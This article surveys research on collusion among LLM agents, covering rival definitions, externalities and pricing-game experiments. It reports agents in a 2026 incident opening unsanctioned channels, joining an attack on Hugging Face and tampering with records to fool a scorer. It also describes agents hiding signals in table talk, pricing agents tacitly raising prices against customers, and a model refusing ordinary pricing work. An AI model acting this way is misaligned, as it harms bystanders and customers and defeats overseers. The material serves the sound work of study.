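# Collusion among LLM agents and the harm it does to third parties

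## What collusion and externality mean when the parties are AI agents

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation that people do not want, either because it harms someone outside the group or because it breaks rules that people set for the agents. The word comes from human dealings, above all cartels, in which rival sellers together keep prices high and customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed. Researchers now also apply it to software that sets prices, negotiates and divides up work, but they disagree about what it should cover there.

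A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a shop's order system, and lets it take many steps on its own. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Models are also easy to duplicate, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this lets developers spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of running copies. Copies of one model share everything it learned in training, but each has its own task and record of events, and two of them may well work for competing firms.

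Most of the time people want agents to cooperate. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident, the company trains its leading models to start subagents, give them parts of a job and exchange information with them through a dedicated tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals. Agents would need largely the same abilities to run a cartel as they use to split up a programming job, so we can't distinguish good cooperation from bad by abilities alone.

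### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, the parties coordinate through messages. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages, and each party watches what the others do and responds. For example, two petrol stations on the same road collude explicitly if their owners phone each other to fix tomorrow's price. If the owners only read each other's signs, and neither cuts its price because the other has matched every past cut by evening, they may tacitly hold the same high price, and drivers pay just as much.

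LLM agents can collude through messages that look like ordinary conversation. In a blackjack experiment from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), one agent counted cards and hid the count in table talk, which its partner decoded and used to size its bets. This is explicit collusion because the two had agreed on the code beforehand, even though anyone else at the table would notice only chat.

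Copies of one model may settle on the same choice without observing one another, because it stands out to all of them. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point. This involves less contact than tacit collusion, and whether it counts as collusion depends on the definition.

### The rival definitions

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by what people intended the system to do. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation in a setting where people did not want it, such as a market. This definition covers nearly every case anyone has worried about, but it does not specify whose wishes count.

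An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, argues that collusion has no more precise definition than the one in its title. If technology firms had agreed to spend less on research, the public would have lost the cheaper chips that their competition produced. An agreement among AI developers to slow down training would have the same structure, and whether it counts as collusion depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

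Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, did look for something more precise. The ordinary notion, as Rose and colleagues restate their account, has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at the expense of others. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the benefit at others' expense, on the ground that the harm is there with or without secrecy and intention. They model the situation as a game in which each player has a utility, U, that depends on the joint policy, meaning the full set of strategies that everyone follows. Take two joint policies, π and π′, a group C of at least two colluders, and a separate group V of at least one victim. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

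U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j in C, and U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i in V.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The strong definition therefore covers only self-enforcing arrangements. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses only the weak definition, because LLM agents do not necessarily play equilibria.

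Under this definition, conduct is collusive only relative to the baseline π, and a different baseline can give different victims. Every colluder must also gain, which is a stricter requirement than it looks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents in the July 2026 incident knowingly risked failing their own task to get information for the group. If gain is measured by an agent's score on its own task, an agent that failed in this way does not count as a colluder.

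The LessWrong essay objects instead that everyone sees themselves as the victim. Suppose an AI agent tries to hack a datacentre, a second AI that monitors it raises the alarm, and human auditors shut the intruder down. The monitor and the auditors are better off and the intruder is worse off, so the inequalities hold. This seems right as far as it goes. The formula identifies who lost, but not whether the loser had any claim to what it lost. A commenter on the essay made a similar point with the example of two friends who improve a business plan together. Their work disadvantages other businesses, but society treats it as fair competition.

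Rose and colleagues leave the judgement of harm to a party outside the group, such as the operator of the platform. They define two or more agents as colluding at a given moment if they have all communicated with one another by then and all take an action that the outside party regards as harmful. Communication can run through intermediaries and includes observing what another agent did earlier, so the petrol stations qualify. If the agents have not communicated in any of these ways, Rose and colleagues call their behaviour coordination instead.

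The strict form of Rose and colleagues' definition also requires the communication to have caused the harmful acts, meaning that without a particular message the agent would not have acted as it did. Checking this requires rerunning events with the message removed, which observers often cannot do, so Rose and colleagues use only the two conditions that can be observed in the data. As a result, two agents that chatted about the weather and later did the same harmful thing independently count as colluding. The choice of judge also matters, because a marketplace that earns sales commissions may profit from higher prices and would be poorly placed to judge a cartel among its sellers.

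The people who investigated the 2026 incidents use words that suggest another test for collusion, which is whether the agents were supposed to communicate or work together. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues call the agents' message board "unsanctioned", and use the same word for agents that helped one another towards the intended solutions to their tasks. OpenAI describes agents with independent tasks collaborating through unintended forms of communication. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson refers to "agents colluding in settings meant to be independent".

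In all of these descriptions, agents together gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend, and nobody has to lose anything. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* also defines collusion without requiring a loss, as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its dealings with other agents. An investigator can apply such a test without measuring any loss, but only where the developers had a clear idea of what they wanted.

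Three cases on which the definitions come apart:

| Case | Joint benefit at a victim's expense (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Communication and harm that outsiders recognise (Rose and colleagues) | Advantage the developers did not intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, with no sight of one another, all make a choice that costs customers money | Yes, if every copy gains | No | Only if the developers meant them to choose otherwise |
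| Agents that should work alone help one another to honest solutions | No, if nobody loses by it | Only if the outside judge regards the help as harmful | Yes |
| Two shops build pricing agents that hold prices up by watching each other | Yes | Yes, if a customer or regulator is the judge | No |

The pricing agents are a difficult case for anyone who relies on developers' intentions alone, because the agents do exactly what their developers wanted and customers pay higher prices as a result.

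### Externalities and the people who bear them

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Two delivery agents that combine their trips create a beneficial externality, because they also reduce traffic for others on the street.

Some of these costs are a normal part of competition rather than a wrong. When a shop cuts its prices and a rival loses customers, the rival loses money because of a decision it had no part in. Economists call this a "pecuniary" externality and treat it as ordinary competition, because the rival's loss is a gain for the shop and its customers. A cartel also does harm through prices, but its buyers lose more than the sellers gain, because some people who would have bought at the competitive price go without.

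Economists usually think of customers as the victims of collusion. Rivals can also lose if two agents in a contest secretly help each other against the rest. A principal whose own agent colludes may profit, as a shop does from a high price, or may be harmed. *Colosseum* (Nakamura et al., 2026) tests for this harm with groups of agents that share a task, such as allocating software tickets or arranging hospital transfers. A few agents that pursue a side goal together can leave the hospital with worse transfers than the group could have managed. The paper measures the damage as regret, the gap between the best result the group could have reached on its task and the result it did reach.

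Overseers are another kind of victim. When a monitoring agent keeps quiet about what a fellow agent did, the people who rely on it may find out only when something else goes wrong. The last kind is bystanders with no connection to the task, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

Definitions differ in how much of this list they cover. The Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1: Preventing Collusion* counted as collusion only cooperation between AI agents that harms humans. Foxabbott and colleagues require the victim to be a player in the game, human or machine, so an analyst who wants to include a bystander must first add it as a player and give it a utility.

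### Two agents and a loading bay

Suppose a baker and a florist each use an agent to schedule deliveries. The two agents agree to share a loading bay, and each shop gains £3 a day. A greengrocer next door had no part in the agreement. It might lose nothing, £2 a day if its vans have to wait a little, or £8 a day if it misses its morning trade.

| Greengrocer's loss | Sum of all gains and losses | Is there a victim? | Does total welfare fall? |
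|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | No | No |
| 2 | +4 | Yes | No |
| 8 | −2 | Yes | Yes |

A loss of 2 harms the victim but still leaves the three shops 4 better off in total. Whether an agreement has a victim and whether it lowers total welfare are therefore different tests, and anyone who uses "collusion" for both will eventually condemn an agreement on evidence for the wrong one. The inequalities of Foxabbott and colleagues show only the direction of each change, so they do not distinguish a loss of 2 from a loss of 8.

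The baker and the florist could pay the greengrocer the 2 pounds it lost and keep 4 between them, leaving nobody worse off. A gain of 6 could not cover a loss of 8. Economists call a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement. A change passes the weaker Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, so it can pass while the greengrocer is still 2 pounds worse off. Adding up gains and losses also assumes that a pound lost by one party matters as much as a pound gained by another, which is easier to accept for bread and flowers than for a late delivery of medicine.

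These numbers are irrelevant to a test based on what the developers intended. If the developers prohibited deals with other firms' agents, the agreement breaks their rule even if the greengrocer loses nothing.

### The question of intent

People who accuse others of collusion usually mean that it was deliberate. With a human cartel, investigators can look for evidence of intent in internal memos. LLM agents often leave a similar record, a written chain of thought about the task, and it sometimes shows intent clearly. Wijk and colleagues report that agents in the July 2026 incident recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". But in one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, where collusion arose without instructions, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

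Even a full record would not settle whose intent matters. A principal may have asked only for higher profit. The developer may have reinforced a behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, some models had learned in training to collaborate through improvised channels, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. As for the agent, Rose and colleagues doubt that LLMs have coherent, consistent utilities, let alone intentions in the human sense.

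Hammond and colleagues avoid much of this by starting from what people want of the system. Foxabbott and colleagues explicitly leave intention out of their definition, but Rose and colleagues object that the utilities still depend on it, because nobody can tell whether an agent is better off without knowing what it wants. The objection matters less in a game with a score. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, for example, takes utilities from realised payoffs and doesn't need to guess at motives. Outside a game there may be no score. Rose and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack, in which the harm was obvious but the benefit to the agents was not. Their own definition therefore depends on what the agents did and how outsiders regard it.

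Secrecy might serve as a substitute, since an agent that hides an agreement presumably has some grasp of how others would take it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued for this because dictionaries define collusion as a secret agreement. Someone replied that friends who secretly plan a surprise party do not collude, "unless they hated the birthday party". The same person granted that secrecy is a useful guide for safety research, because as long as humans are more powerful than AI systems, the most frightening forms of unwanted coordination would have to be secret. Secrecy also does not fit the 2026 incident well, though almost everyone called it collusion. The agents did try to tamper with their own records, but where Wijk and colleagues found reasoning about this, the aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people.

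## How pricing agents can keep prices high without agreeing to

Economists study tacit collusion, such as that between the two petrol stations, with a repeated pricing game. Most experiments on pricing agents use the same version of this game.

### The repeated pricing game

Suppose two shops each sell their own brand of coffee. In each round, both shops set their prices at the same time, and then customers decide where to buy. Before the next round, each shop sees both prices and its own sales and profit. Some customers like one brand enough to pay extra for it, so they don't all go to the cheaper shop. Some buy nothing if both prices are high.

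The game uses a logit demand rule to divide the customers. The share who buy from shop 1 is

q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where p is a shop's price, a is the quality of its product, and a₀ is the appeal of the outside option, which is to buy nothing. The parameter μ stands for differentiation, or how different the two products seem to customers. When μ is close to 0, a tiny difference in price moves nearly everyone. A shop's profit is (p − c) × q, where c is the cost of one unit.

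Later experiments mostly copy their values from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which sets quality to 2, cost to 1, the outside option to 0 and differentiation to 0.25.

At the competitive price, neither shop gains by changing its own price in a single round. A higher price earns more on each sale but loses customers, and the two effects balance when p = c + μ/(1 − q). With the standard values, that price is about 1.47. If customers had to buy from one of the shops, a formula in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) gives a price of exactly 1.5, so the option of buying nothing lowers the price by only about 0.03.

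It matters much more for the monopoly price. A single owner of both shops would lose sales only when customers left altogether, not when they switched between the two. The condition becomes p = c + μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of about 1.92. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports the two benchmarks as 1.473 and 1.925.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of customers | Own profit per round |
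|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.3375 |
| The shop undercuts its rival as profitably as it can | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.4117 |
| The rival undercuts the shop in the same way | 1.925 | 1.662 | 22% | 0.2008 |

### The collusion index

Researchers summarise an experiment by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

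Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The collusion index is 0 if the shops earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would.

The index Δ is an imperfect guide to prices because profits do not rise in proportion to them. If both shops charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, Δ is already about 0.71, because profits barely change near the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, profits fall again. Two shops that charge more than the monopoly price can therefore have the same Δ as two shops with much lower prices, although customers of the more expensive shops are worse off.

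### When high prices hold

If the shops set prices only once, each would have a reason to undercut the monopoly price. Undercutting raises a shop's profit from 0.3375 to 0.4117 and leaves its rival with less than it would have earned under competition. But when there are more rounds, the rival can respond in the next one.

Suppose both shops charge the monopoly price for as long as both have always done so, and answer any price cut by charging the competitive price for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Whether a price cut pays then depends on how much a shop values the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one pound of profit in the next round, so an impatient shop has a low δ. Write π_M for the monopoly profit, π_D for the profit from the best one-round deviation and π_N for the competitive profit. A shop that never cuts its price earns a total of

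π_M + δπ_M + δ²π_M + … = π_M / (1 − δ)

and a shop that cuts its price now earns

π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ).

Staying at the high price is at least as good as cutting it when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N) = (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

This threshold is low. Calvano and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, and at that value the profit lost to permanent competition is worth about 29 times the one-round gain from cutting the price. Colluding on a lower price requires even less patience, with a threshold of about 0.235 for a shared price of 1.77. Sellers that change prices every hour have a discount factor very close to 1 from one round to the next, so impatience is unlikely to keep them from colluding.

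*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses grim trigger strategies in a similar game and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other. They are also harder to sustain when a seller has poor data about its rival's prices, because it cannot reliably notice a price cut and so cannot credibly threaten to punish one.

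The inequality also does not imply that sellers will collude, because charging the competitive price in every round is an equilibrium too, whatever the discount factor. The calculation shows that high prices can last once both sellers expect punishment, but it does not explain how that expectation would arise between two programs that have never communicated.

### Programs that learned to punish

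Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 allowed prices there are 225 situations, and therefore 3,375 estimates. After each round the program updates one of them:

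new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time. It starts with no knowledge of the market, and nobody instructs it to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in each setting they tried, and the average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across those settings. In their main setting it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

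To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program dropped its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. Both then raised their prices again, usually returning to the earlier level within five to seven rounds. The program that had cut its price lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profits on average, and across all sessions the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

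The programs never learned grim trigger strategies. Calvano and colleagues say this is because the programs experimented with random prices, so sooner or later one would have cut its price by accident and both would have been stuck in a long price war. After a short punishment, the programs can return to high prices.

The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion could not work. When they had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish, they earned only slightly more than under competition. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39, the index fell to 0.16. The coarse grid of allowed prices could account for most of that 0.16.

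The main weakness of the result is that the programs took so long to settle. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds, which is nearly a century at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. The programs also learned behavior specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it recovered.

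Newer learning methods can reach collusion faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put a more advanced learning program into the same game, and it could reach a collusive outcome within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly prices. But punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. In the rest, the programs typically missed a gain of only a few hundredths of a percent by not cutting their prices.

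Some economists doubt that the price wars in these experiments are punishments. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that the programs also start aggressive price wars after a rival *raises* its price, which a seller has no obvious reason to punish. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from them. Lambin has since argued that high prices come from two programs learning at the same time, and that the apparent punishment schemes are spurious.

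This objection is serious, and it is consistent with a result from the original experiment. When Calvano and colleagues mapped a pair of learned strategies in full, the programs reacted to almost any unfamiliar pair of prices by moving to low prices and then climbing back. This reaction deters price cuts whatever its origin, but it is much weaker evidence that the programs learned it because it deters them.

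### High prices without threats

The dispute matters because many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, use punishment to define collusion. On this view, high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Either the threat of punishment keeps prices high, or at least one seller has failed to notice that a price cut would raise its profit. Firms would presumably soon replace software that made bad mistakes of this kind, so regulators could concentrate on threats of punishment.

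In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that prices can also stay high without threats. Their main model is simpler than the logit game. Prices lie between 0 and 1, the number of buyers never changes, and the cheaper seller gets all of them. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0 because each seller would undercut anything higher.

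One seller, the learner, uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which shrinks its regret per round towards zero. Regret here is the gap between what a seller earned and what it would have earned with the best single price in hindsight. This differs from the group's regret on a shared task in *Colosseum*. The other seller, the follower, draws its price each round from fixed odds, so it never reacts to the learner and cannot threaten it.

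Suppose the follower picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the follower's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 a round. Against an ordinary competitor, it would have had to keep cutting its price. The follower makes the sale in the other half of the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 a round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to 0.

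The follower can do better by choosing high prices more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best odds for choosing each price, with up to 200 possible prices. With 100 prices, these odds make all prices from 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner, with a slight advantage for the highest. The learner then charges 0.98, and the follower undercuts it in most rounds. Each earns about 0.37, and buyers pay around 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price. The claim that prices reach at least two thirds of the monopoly level depends on these computations, because the proof guarantees only a much smaller fraction.

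If the learner uses a stricter kind of algorithm, called no-swap-regret, its owner has little to gain by switching to other software, even though a competitor is taking advantage of the learner. A no-swap-regret algorithm could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. The two sellers are then in equilibrium, so neither could gain more than a negligible amount per round by changing to *any* other algorithm. Prices stay high even though neither seller is threatening the other.

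Whether prices stay high depends on which strategies the two sellers use. In 2024 Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and two students showed that prices become competitive when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. He proposes allowing only these algorithms. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, he said that the case with the random follower is not collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he said, and a single seller must be able to avoid it through its own actions.

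This is a reasonable way to use the word if the aim is to decide whom to blame, since the learner only responded sensibly to the prices it faced, but it is less helpful to the buyers. If the buyers count as players, the case meets even the strong definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, because both sellers gain, the buyers lose, and the arrangement is self-enforcing. The case fits the definition of Rose and colleagues less well, because information flows only from the follower to the learner. Punishment can still be evidence of collusion, but its absence doesn't show that prices are competitive.

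Prices can also stay high because of a lasting mistake about demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that use a common and much simpler method. Each seller estimates from its own past sales how customers respond to its price, without accounting for competitors' prices, then charges the price that looks most profitable. If two sellers happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers because the other has also become more expensive. Each concludes that its customers care little about price and keeps its price high.

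Baek and colleagues prove that prices can reach the monopoly level in this way, without punishment or communication, if the sellers start by trying similar prices. Simulations based on the Boston rental market also produced prices above the competitive level. These sellers misunderstand their market, but they earn more than they would under competition, so their owners have little reason to look for the error.

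Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, also argue against looking for hidden signals between the programs. They prove that, in some games, programs that learn to make full use of their experience cannot avoid producing information that is valuable to one another, even if each sees only its own payoffs. Information that passes between programs through the market is therefore a poor sign of collusion, because competitive learning can produce it too.

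### What a language model changes

Q-learning programs have to learn that high prices are profitable by playing in the market, which takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Large language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put language models into the logit game for 300 rounds and gave them recent prices, their own results and their notes from the previous round, but not the demand rule. The models were charging more than the competitive price well before the 300 rounds ended.

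Pricing agents also start with some information about how sellers behave. Keppo and colleagues point out that the training text of language models includes textbook treatments of competition among a few firms. A model may therefore predict that a price cut will start a price war without having observed one, and the grim trigger calculation depends on this prediction. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents wrote about avoiding price wars, and they charged more when the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding them into the agents' notes. Nobody has yet traced this caution to particular texts or stages of training.

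Small differences in the wording of an owner's instructions can change the prices a language model sets. Fish and colleagues told all their agents to maximise long-run profit, but also reminded some that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and those agents charged less. The agents without the reminder answered correctly when asked about this directly, so the reminder seems to have made the fact more prominent in the agents' decisions rather than given them new information.

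A language model's patience depends on the wording of its instructions. In a Q-learning program, someone sets the discount factor as a number, such as 0.95. Keppo and colleagues set it for language models by describing in the instructions how far ahead to maximise profits. A shop owner who writes "in the long run" is also choosing a discount factor, probably without knowing it.

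## What pricing experiments with language models have found

Language models have charged more than the competitive price in most experimental markets, often within the first hundred rounds and without any instruction to cooperate. The size of the gap depends on which model sets the price, which competitors it faces and how its owner has set it up. Many of these experiments use the logit game with its standard values, which give two sellers a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

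### Two sellers that cannot talk

Before having models compete, Fish and colleagues tested whether five models could each set a sensible price in a market without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and no other model found it in any run. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once on the ground that pricing advice might take advantage of consumers. The main experiment therefore used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions.

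Without the reminder that undercutting increases sales, the two agents together earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than a monopolist would. Agents given the reminder charged an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Their reported profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.55, which means they still gained about half of the extra profit a cartel could have.

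The researchers then tried to make the agents impatient, at the suggestion of the economist Joseph Harrington. They kept the reminder and added that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory this should make collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes the agents think about it more. An owner who tells an agent in general terms how to value future profit may therefore not get the level of patience they asked for.

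GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a model that reasons better might have priced quite differently. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test that used the instructions without the reminder, with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, but the profits imply an index of about 0.43, some way short of a perfect cartel. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have had an index of about 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, rounds or sellers.

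Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality. In an auction, agents showed the same tendency by bidding low. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competing bidders should bid nearly the full value and make almost no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits each kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, at the auctioneer's expense. Agents told that higher bids win more auctions kept 0.6%.

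### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices partly to a fear of price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans were about price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, the price rose by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials. Replacing the plan with one to undercut the competitor lowered the price by 0.038.

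The researchers also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, which alone could have changed prices. But they did this in both sets of trials, and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the plans must have mattered.

It is less clear that a price cut would really have led to a price war. In the runs without the reminder, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower. With the reminder, it was about 0.2 cents lower. If sellers responded at the higher of these rates to a cut from the monopoly price to 1.66, the most profitable deviation for one round, the competitor would lower its price by less than 3 cents. The seller that made the cut would earn about 0.40 in the next round instead of 0.34, so punishment this mild would not deter a seller that understood it.

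This calculation applies an estimate based on small, everyday price changes to a large price cut, which agents might punish much more harshly. Even so, these agents may have kept their prices high because they predicted a punishment that their competitor would not have carried out.

### Whether differences between sellers break it

Collusion is probably easiest between two copies of one model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ. They used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

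Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had a discount factor of 0, so that only the current round counted, the average fell to 1.62, or 10% above the competitive level. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 priced competitively. The explicit number changed how patiently the agents behaved, unlike the vague preference for early profit in the GPT-4 experiment.

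Unequal data had a slightly larger effect. When one agent could not see its competitor's past prices, the average price was 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. In a typical run, the better-informed agent first tried higher prices, got no response and then undercut its competitor. It ended at 1.55 while the other stayed at 1.60. This fits what the paper's grim trigger analysis predicts.

Prices were also low when a language model faced a Q-learning program that had trained against another such program. They ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning, and they did not settle within 1,000 rounds in any run. Keppo and colleagues think that the program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But Q-learning programs also collude badly with other Q-learning programs they have not trained with, so the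 explanation may be simpler.

Pairing models of different sizes did not help customers. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two models of equal size, but that price was still 21% above the competitive level.

The results for more than two sellers need a correction. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The condition p = c + μ/(1 − q) gives its value.

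| Sellers | Average price reached | Rise over 1.47, as reported | Competitive price for this number | Rise over that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Measured against the right benchmark, prices with four sellers were as far above the competitive level as prices with two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even their lowest price in the final round was about 15% above the competitive level. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they may have chosen it because it is a round number rather than because they had worked out what a cartel would charge. Prices fell between three sellers and five, as economists would expect, but prices with five sellers were further above the competitive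 level than the reported 3% suggests.

A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, five for each market, is even less consistent with the idea that collusion is fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, but all three prices are above the monopoly price. When both sellers charge 2.31, they lose so many customers that their collusion index is only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 at 2.00. Unequal patience therefore probably raised the sellers' profits by bringing the price closer to the monopoly price.

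### Markets that mix models from different companies

Competing shops may well buy their pricing agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers into the logit game, each run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano or a DeepSeek Flash model. These are the companies' cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest available level. The four sellers either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

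The table shows eight of these experiments. The last column gives consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, on a scale from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
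| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

In 14 of 20 runs of the GPT market, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. The agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the whole market followed whichever seller had moved last. The sellers still earned less than they would have under competition, which puts the collusion index below 0. The index can therefore be misleading, because a value below 0 looks like fierce competition even when customers pay more than they would to a cartel.

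Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where the market settled at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent had opened. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit and could have earned far more by cutting its own price, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek had a higher index than the average of the two models' single-model markets. Lee attributes this to Gemini opening with the highest prices and most agents no longer adjusting theirs after about 30 rounds, which leaves prices wherever they are by then. Claude always opened at 2.50, so prices in markets with Claude but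 not Gemini started falling from a lower level.

The evidence for particular pairs is weak. None of the effects of mixing is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between two days of data collection. The evidence is stronger for the market with one of each model, where the index was well below the single-model average on both days and half of the runs ended near the competitive price.

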